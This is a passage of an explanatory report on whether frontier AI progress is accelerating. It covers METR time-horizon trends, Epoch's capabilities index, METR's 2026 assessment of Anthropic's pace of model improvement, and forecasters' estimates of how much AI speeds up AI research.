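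| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days it grows sevenfold, and at 89 days about seventeenfold.

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in later years, but the rate depends on the tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the estimated growth between them faster. The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

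Errors in the measured time humans take to complete tasks affect the trend less than they affect any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate the same. But if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, those tasks would look too short and the true trend would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

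The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. The uneven scale could therefore explain some of the acceleration in 2024.

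The acceleration can't all come from that range, because growth stayed fast afterwards. The time horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. Between those lengths, longer tasks do get harder for AI.

### Too few long tasks

METR's horizon estimates have become less certain as models have improved. It puts Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The revised task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them, relying on estimates for the rest.

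Small differences in success rate now change a model's measured time horizon a lot. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success but only one hour for 80%, which implies a very shallow curve of success rate against task length. With the same slope, a 55% success rate on 14-hour tasks would have put its 50% horizon above 20 hours.

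METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

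That November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, and the length of task models could complete was doubling every four months on the earlier chart. Models did much worse where success required judgement. METR staff found none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

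### How an index combines different tests

A capabilities index can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the calculation for an index of mathematics questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))]

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. A computer finds the values of *θ*, *b* and *a* that best match all the recorded answers. The ECI uses the same idea to combine 37 benchmarks. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

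This makes it possible to add harder questions once models have mastered the old ones. But the size of a point is arbitrary, so "accelerating" means only that scores rise faster on this scale. The same results could form a straighter or steeper line on a different scale.

### Telling a jump from a faster trend

A single large improvement can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds an extra 8 points. The index rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual rate, but the following year it rises 15 again.

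To separate the two, analysts can fit

score = *α* + *βt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *t*₀) + error

where *D* is 0 before a possible break at time *t*₀ and 1 afterwards. The size of the jump is *c*, and *d* is the lasting change in slope. With only one model after the break, many combinations of *c* and *d* fit equally well. Analysts need several later models to tell them apart.

Epoch tested eight curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to earlier models' scores and measured how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months. Then it added another data point and repeated the process. This method penalises curves that fit past scores closely but predict later ones badly.

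Progress since 2023 had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Overall, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, Epoch used its logarithm, on which steady doubling is a straight line.

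The acceleration persisted when Epoch AI changed which models it counted, for example by using only record-setting models or all the main releases from three companies. The growth rate is less certain, since several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Epoch also chose its curves already knowing that reasoning models had arrived, an advantage that a forecaster in early 2024 would not have had. According to Todd, Epoch has dated the start of the ECI's faster trend to early 2024, some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

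The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not trained them much for these conditions. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that progress sped up everywhere, because the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

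### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview again raised the question of whether AI progress is accelerating in April 2026. It came two months after Opus 4.6, but its score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was higher by about six months' worth of progress.

One model can establish little about acceleration, since Anthropic's estimates vary widely with the model chosen as the start of the faster trend. If the trend began with Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began with Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

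Outside analysts placed Mythos roughly on the existing trend of the public ECI. A likely reason their chart differs from Anthropic's is that Anthropic's compares Mythos with the company's own earlier models, while theirs compares it with the whole industry's. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so by catching up it could beat its own trend while staying on the industry's. Todd first suspected that the charts differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks, but a commenter on Todd's article pointed out that the outside estimate was just Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale. The choice of benchmarks therefore can't explain the difference, though it could affect both charts.

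Todd considered catching up, or chance, one of the two most plausible explanations for the jump. The other was an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggests it was much bigger. Anthropic can't keep increasing model size at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, from a smaller class of model, came out days later and was back on Anthropic's old trend.

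Todd also considered a lasting change, in which AI learns general planning and error correction and can then handle ever longer tasks. The commenter objected that a junior programmer's ability to work alone for several weeks does not mean they can lead a project for years.

AI help with the research was probably too small to explain a tripled pace. Anthropic's staff said Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which better software accounts for two-thirds of progress, that would make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. Even if their productivity had really quadrupled, overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the advances to human research, but it kept the details secret.

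Later models make it less likely that there was only a one-time jump. In November, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well. If so, both sides of the debate would be partly right, with a larger model causing the jump and something else steepening the trend.

### Mixed signals in late 2026

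The newest public evidence is mixed on whether there has been another break in the trend. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend. The ECI and METR's index, the MCI, show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that gains less than others could get much better at predicting text while its test scores improve by less.

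AI performance may also be improving more slowly on work inside companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with data from real tasks. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap alone does not show whether progress is accelerating, since a model can improve equally fast from a lower starting point. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the projections did from June to October, which is more relevant. However, four months is a short period, and staff may have given the agents messier tasks as the models improved.

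### What could have caused a change

AI assistance can't explain most of the 2024 break. Anthropic did not release Claude Code until February 2025, and its staff later estimated that Claude had made them only 20% more productive in mid-2024. By the same formula, a 20% gain would speed up overall progress by about 7%, whereas Epoch found a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models.

Reasoning training is a better explanation. Companies used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, on problems whose answers a computer could check. They also let models use more compute for each answer. Both efforts started small, so companies could expand them very quickly at first, but they can't afford to keep up that pace once these efforts take up a large part of the budget. Compute, staff and investment also grew over the same years, which makes it harder to isolate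 any single cause.

AI could be speeding up research even if the trend is steady, because new improvements may take more effort to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, the next point on an index might require twice as much research as a point did two years ago, while people and compute provide only 1.5 times as much. Without AI, progress would fall to three-quarters of its old rate. If AI multiplied research effort by 1.33, the trend would stay straight, even though progress would be a third faster than without AI.

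The possible causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| One unusually large model | A single jump, then the old slope |
| Reasoning training | Faster gains on checkable tasks, slowing as this training uses up more of the budget |
| More compute | Little acceleration among models trained with equal compute |
| AI assistance | A slope that keeps rising as agents improve, even after allowing for compute and staff |

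If AI assistance is accelerating progress, each increase in researchers' uplift should come before an increase in the pace of progress, with a delay while the company turns new findings into a finished model. Companies that give their researchers better agents should also pull ahead of rivals with similar growth in compute and staff. Wider gains, including on tasks that companies don't train for directly, would make reasoning training a less likely cause of the acceleration.

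Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies rarely publish how much compute each model used or how much AI helped to build it. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR had access to some of that information at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration.

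## An outside assessment from inside Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. On November 5 it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. A task is well specified if a computer program or a language model can grade the result. METR had better data than anyone else outside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

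### What METR could examine

The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw figures on training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and measurements from both main stages of training, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

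According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on the scores Anthropic gave it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, though METR got more data than it had expected.

Knowing when most employees could first use each model was useful, because release dates can make steady progress look uneven. If a company finishes one model in January and another in April but releases both in April, outsiders see nothing for three months and then a sudden improvement. Internal dates avoid this problem and also allow comparisons with models the company never released.

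### How much faster the models improved

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method. Anthropic combines its own results with Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap too little for AECI scores to be compared directly with public ECI scores.

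According to dprkay's reading of METR's chart, recent models gained about 29 points a year. METR put this at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. At that rate, the past year's gain would have taken almost two years.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
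| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, it doesn't cover the choice of which models to include, so the total uncertainty is larger.

The range from 1.1x to 2.9x comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose an old model solves 60% of a set of tasks and a new one solves 90%. The size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra tasks are than the rest. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores can't rule out an acceleration as small as 10%.

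According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4x, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including those companies' models could make Anthropic's recent progress look smaller than it was.

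A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate the estimate. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent gain of 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45x.

METR's overall judgement of 2x also takes the redacted evidence into account. Most but not all of the team agreed with it. The team also warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to define, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026). That matters because, within AI research, the evidence that AI helps is weakest for choosing what to study.

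### A single jump or a steeper trend

Mowshowitz notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview brought a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer unreleased models make this less likely. They raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to 1.9x.

They may add less evidence than their number suggests, though, because two of them have the same dates as released models, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of those models. dprkay's alternative, a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller acceleration, also holds up if researchers needed ten weeks to start benefiting from Mythos, in which case the later slope is 1.69 times the old one.

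dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. If the pace was still rising, a straight line through the whole year would understate how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. The chart has too few models, with too much uncertainty in their scores, to settle this.

### Compute, hiring and reasoning training

METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures on training compute, says it is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Compute can still contribute to progress without speeding it up. If a company triples its training compute every year, its models can keep improving at a steady pace, but compute would have to grow faster than before to explain a faster pace.

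METR's finding on training compute does not refute Tadepalli's argument that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, because that argument depends on growth in the compute researchers use for experiments, not in training compute. As dprkay points out, a larger training run could still explain a single jump at Mythos, even if training compute did not grow faster over the year as a whole.

Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. But steady growth in staff, like steady growth in compute, would not explain an acceleration. For hiring to explain it, Anthropic would have to be adding research capacity faster than it did before October 2025, for example by hiring unusually good people.

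The most specific objection to METR's explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of LessWrong posts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models emerged. nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

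On this view, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the best models in the industry did not speed up twice and end up improving four times as fast. Hardly anyone credits AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about what kept the pace high by October 2026, and its explanation requires AI to have replaced other causes over the year as the main source of the extra speed. That could have happened, but AECI can't be used to show it, because a single straight line through the year gives no sign of a change in cause. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that this change happened.

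The interviews give some support to METR's view. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding up a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI they were testing many more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research in this way. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted, so not all of the missing evidence points towards AI.

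METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. According to Chan and Huamani, Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back progress. Mowshowitz notes that outsiders can't assess this finding in detail because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

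### What the 80% estimate implies

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that this is a subjective estimate. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace, so if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. The AI progress multiplier would then be 2 divided by 1.2, or 1.67x.

More generally, if the pace is *P* times its old level and AI caused a share *s* of the increase, the multiplier is

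*P* / [*P* − *s*(*P* − 1)]

| Pace compared with before | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the increase | Multiplier if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 1.50x | 2.14x |

These figures compare the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already giving some help, so the multiplier compared with no AI would be somewhat higher. METR's headline figure of 2x is still larger than METR's best guess for the effect of AI.

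### Staff who feel 12 times faster

In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. They voted with emoji reactions in Slack, a workplace chat program. According to Brinsa, METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In an emoji poll, people can see how their colleagues voted and choose whether to answer.

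The polls are not necessarily inconsistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, because individual speed and company-wide progress are different quantities. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers would have to be:

1. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If AI speeds up only software, the pace of software progress must rise by about 2.5 to 3 times for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
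2. Software progress needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of the software speedup, or about 4x to 9x.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more uplift, and Cotra guesses that the present figure is about 10x.

This is close to the 12x from the polls, but the match is weak confirmation because Cotra says substantially higher or lower values are plausible. Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour slightly more weight and leaves out the third step, requires a researcher uplift of only about 3.5x for a multiplier of 1.67x. If researchers' whole job had become 12 times faster, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast under the same formula, near the top of the range METR considers plausible.

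Employees may also have been thinking mainly of coding or tasks that suit AI. They had little reason to count days spent waiting for a training run. In April, Redwood Research had called for an outside group to survey or interview Anthropic's staff because the company's own survey was hard to interpret. METR did the interviews, but the polls have many of the same problems as the earlier survey.

### Anthropic's changing account of its pace

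Anthropic's own public estimates rose quickly during 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview system card | Doubling overall progress would take about ten times the observed uplift |
| August, public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private risk report | Central estimate just below 2x, and more than 2x is plausible |
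| September, Opus 5.5 system card | A speedup of at least 1.5x |
| Autumn, Haiku system card | About 1.7x |
| Early November, stock market filing | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| November 10, amended filing | The company has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The private August report is the most revealing. METR calculated that one of its leading indicators, a measure that can show a change before finished models do, implied an acceleration of 1.97x. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97x and 2x is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

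Anthropic had some reason to be cautious, because it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote privately that an acceleration of more than a factor of 2 seemed plausible, while the public report gave a definite "not yet". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found Anthropic's staff survey to be weak evidence and urged the company to report more leading indicators. The August review shows the value of these indicators, which may reveal an acceleration while tests of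 current models still suggest low risk.

The wording of the threshold helps explain the November 10 announcement. According to Cotra, the company only has to *expect* a doubled pace plausibly caused by AI, not to have observed one. Anthropic said in its amended filing that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued from METR's findings that the company had already crossed the threshold.

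The shift since April means that the pace rose very quickly in a few months, that Anthropic's April estimate of what a doubling would take was much too high, or both. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

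Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is plausible, since a competitor could use details of a successful training method. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, in a post that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes.

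METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz thinks the hidden evidence makes METR's case stronger than it appears in the public version. It may, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even the full data might therefore not give a precise answer.

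METR's independence also matters more when others can't check its work. METR relies on donations and accepted no payment from Anthropic, but it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. It also needs AI companies to keep giving it access. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly recommended METR as a suitable outside evaluator during the assessment. These ties could make METR reluctant to criticise the company, although it criticised both of the risk reports it reviewed. METR also doesn't seem to have set out to confirm a large acceleration, since Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected one.

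No comparable outside assessment of OpenAI appears to be public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's own reports cover its agents, experiments and computing costs but don't estimate how much faster its models improve because of AI. METR's finding therefore applies only to Anthropic, and the acceleration at OpenAI could be larger or smaller.

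## What experts estimate the present multiplier to be

Few people have published an estimate of the AI progress multiplier, and many of them draw on each other's work. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt thought AI was making overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. By November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the figure at 1.7. They based their estimate on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the rise partly reflects a change in the evidence used, not only in how much AI helps.

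### Early guesses close to 1x

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts depend heavily on the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI better than the best human researchers would speed up software progress 25-fold, and a vastly better one 250-fold.

In late 2024, four frontier AI researchers answered a survey about how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI systems from after 2022. Their median answer was 1.15x. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters thought this was too high because at least two of the four seemed to have confused faster work with faster progress. The forecasters' own rough guess for December 2024 was 1.05x.

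In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's original model. The new model assumed that AI would help less in the years before it could do all the coding, a major reason it predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. When a reader objected that AI had not yet meaningfully accelerated research, one of the forecasters replied that the model was consistent with this, since their median settings put the present effect on software research at only 1.1x.

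### Greenblatt's estimates for April 2026

Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that AI was making engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times in January. "Engineering" includes design decisions and meetings with other engineers as well as coding. Greenblatt wrote the piece just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

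The 1.6x figure measures researcher uplift for engineering only. Greenblatt thinks new-task uplift might be 3x to 20x. He estimates that AI speeds up overall progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x, after allowing for researchers' other work, compute and data.

After the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up engineering by 1.75x and researchers' labour as a whole by 1.55x. By Greenblatt's formula, the 1.55x figure would make software progress 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast, in line with the earlier estimate. Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the labour figure closer to 1.5x than to the 4x in the company's survey. According to Redwood Research, learning that the 4x was real would have shortened Greenblatt's median forecast for full coding automation from four years to 1.3 years.

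These labour figures describe how much faster AI makes the existing staff. Greenblatt considers extra staff less useful than extra speed, so an estimate expressed in extra staff should be higher for the same amount of AI help.

The multiplier also varies by company. Greenblatt expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic more than OpenAI, and OpenAI substantially more than Google DeepMind, though DeepMind's staff might have been using Anthropic's models.

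### A coding estimate in August

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the present uplift in coding to forecast coding automation. Kokotajlo's median estimate of that uplift was 2x. He treated the 1.04x from METR's repeat trial as something like a lower bound. He also considered Anthropic's staff survey, which averaged 4x, and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for research labour.

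The simplest version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimate of that interval was five months, and he expected coding to be fully automated at an uplift of about 20x. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and would put full automation of coding in spring 2028.

The present value matters less to this forecast than one might expect. If coding uplift in August was 1.5x instead of 2x, the forecast date would be one doubling, or five months, later. If uplift was 2x but the doubling time was 3.5 months instead of five, a figure the forecasters derived from Anthropic's surveys, the wait would fall from 21 months to 15.

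### Revisions after METR's assessment

In November, Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings about Anthropic into a multiplier of 1.7x. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November at less than 4%.

The forecasters concluded that their model had been wrong. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to build AI researchers it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They cite METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

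But a result that seemed so unlikely is also a reason to question the report. Suppose a true multiplier of at least 1.7x would make METR's findings ten times as likely as a lower one would. The findings would then raise a 4% chance of such a multiplier to about 29%. The model's 4% was only part of the forecasters' view, and they had other evidence by November, but anyone who took the model seriously in August should still have some doubt about 1.7x.

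The table lists the estimates by date. "Implied" marks figures calculated from a source's other numbers.

| Date | Source | Researchers' labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Survey of four researchers | | 1.15x | |
| December 2024 | *AI 2027* forecasters | | 1.05x | |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI Futures model, one forecaster's settings | | 1.1x | |
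| Start of April 2026 | Redwood Research | 1.6x (engineering only) | | 1.15x to 1.2x |
| Later in April 2026 | Redwood Research | 1.55x | 1.27x (implied) | 1.18x (implied) |
| July 2026 | Kwa, for Anthropic | 2.5x | | |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | 2x (coding only) | | |
| November 6, 2026 | Cotra, for Anthropic | About 10x | 2x to 3x | About 2x |
| November 10, 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, for Anthropic | | | 1.7x |
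| November 28, 2026 | Tadepalli, for Anthropic | | | Below 1.33x (implied) |

The estimates in the last three rows start from the same METR assessment. Tadepalli assumes that the pace doubled, and gets a lower figure by attributing more of the increase to extra compute for experiments.

The April and November figures are hard to reconcile without very fast growth. By Greenblatt's formula, November's multiplier of 1.7x requires researchers' labour to be about 3.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If labour was 1.55 times as fast in April, the gain rose from 55% to about 270% in seven months, doubling about every three months. That is possible, since much better models arrived in between, but April's figure may instead have been too low or November's too high.

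Forecasters also disagree about how to convert labour uplift into overall progress. Greenblatt's formula requires a labour uplift of 5.3x to double the pace of overall progress, while the AI Futures model, as Greenblatt understands it, requires about 8x.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* predicted that by early 2026 the leading company would be making algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI than without it. Greenblatt's April range for overall progress implies a smaller algorithmic speedup of roughly 22% to 30%, if algorithms account for two-thirds of progress.

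In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) similarly found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Uplift in software research was further behind. A critic pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, it was only 17% of what they had predicted by then.

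Yet in November the same group calculated that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The swing is partly due to how they graded the prediction in February, when they had no measurement of the multiplier and compared an old guess with a newer one. The multiplier looked so far behind then mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was about where the scenario had begun.

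Benchmark forecasts are easier to check than estimates of the multiplier. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed with two other groups, forecasters expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. These results don't test the forecasters' views on the multiplier.

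Data from real work make *AI 2027* look far too optimistic about what AI can do alone. According to Naam, the tasks that the scenario expected AI to complete with 80% reliability were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 114 times as long as Google's. This is another reason to be cautious about saying that reality is ahead of *AI 2027*, although the scenario could still have underestimated how much AI speeds up the people using it.

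No formal survey of forecasters seems to have asked for the present multiplier. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) about a future acceleration of more than threefold. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the present multiplier either.

### Why some researchers expect less

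The best-known sceptics, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), do not estimate the multiplier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of automated AI research seriously, but they object that most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

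That is good evidence that the agents could not replace researchers, but weaker evidence about the multiplier, which depends on what people achieve with agents. A researcher who chooses the question and discards the agents' bad results may still work much faster.

Greenblatt expects much faster automation but sees a similar gap. In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI could often complete easily checked software projects that would take the best human experts months or even years. On a random sample of engineering tasks inside an AI company, weighted by value, Greenblatt estimated that AI would match a typical engineer only on tasks of up to about five hours. Progress on the easily checked projects still led Greenblatt to almost double the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify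 SWE tasks*. The two sides mainly disagree about how much the gap will hold back research.

Narayanan gave further reasons for doubt in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work it had automated. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan expects something similar in research, with people handing AI any task they can specify but still having to do the work between tasks that is hard to put into words.

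Narayanan also argues that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge, as happened with the agents in Wen and colleagues' project. Narayanan says it is probably too early to tell whether AI companies will have this problem.

METR's finding of doubled progress is the strongest evidence against a multiplier close to 1. But it covers well-specified tasks, where sceptics also expect rapid improvement, so it doesn't refute their argument about open-ended work. A similar acceleration on open-ended research would be much harder for them to explain.

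### Shared evidence and no way to keep score

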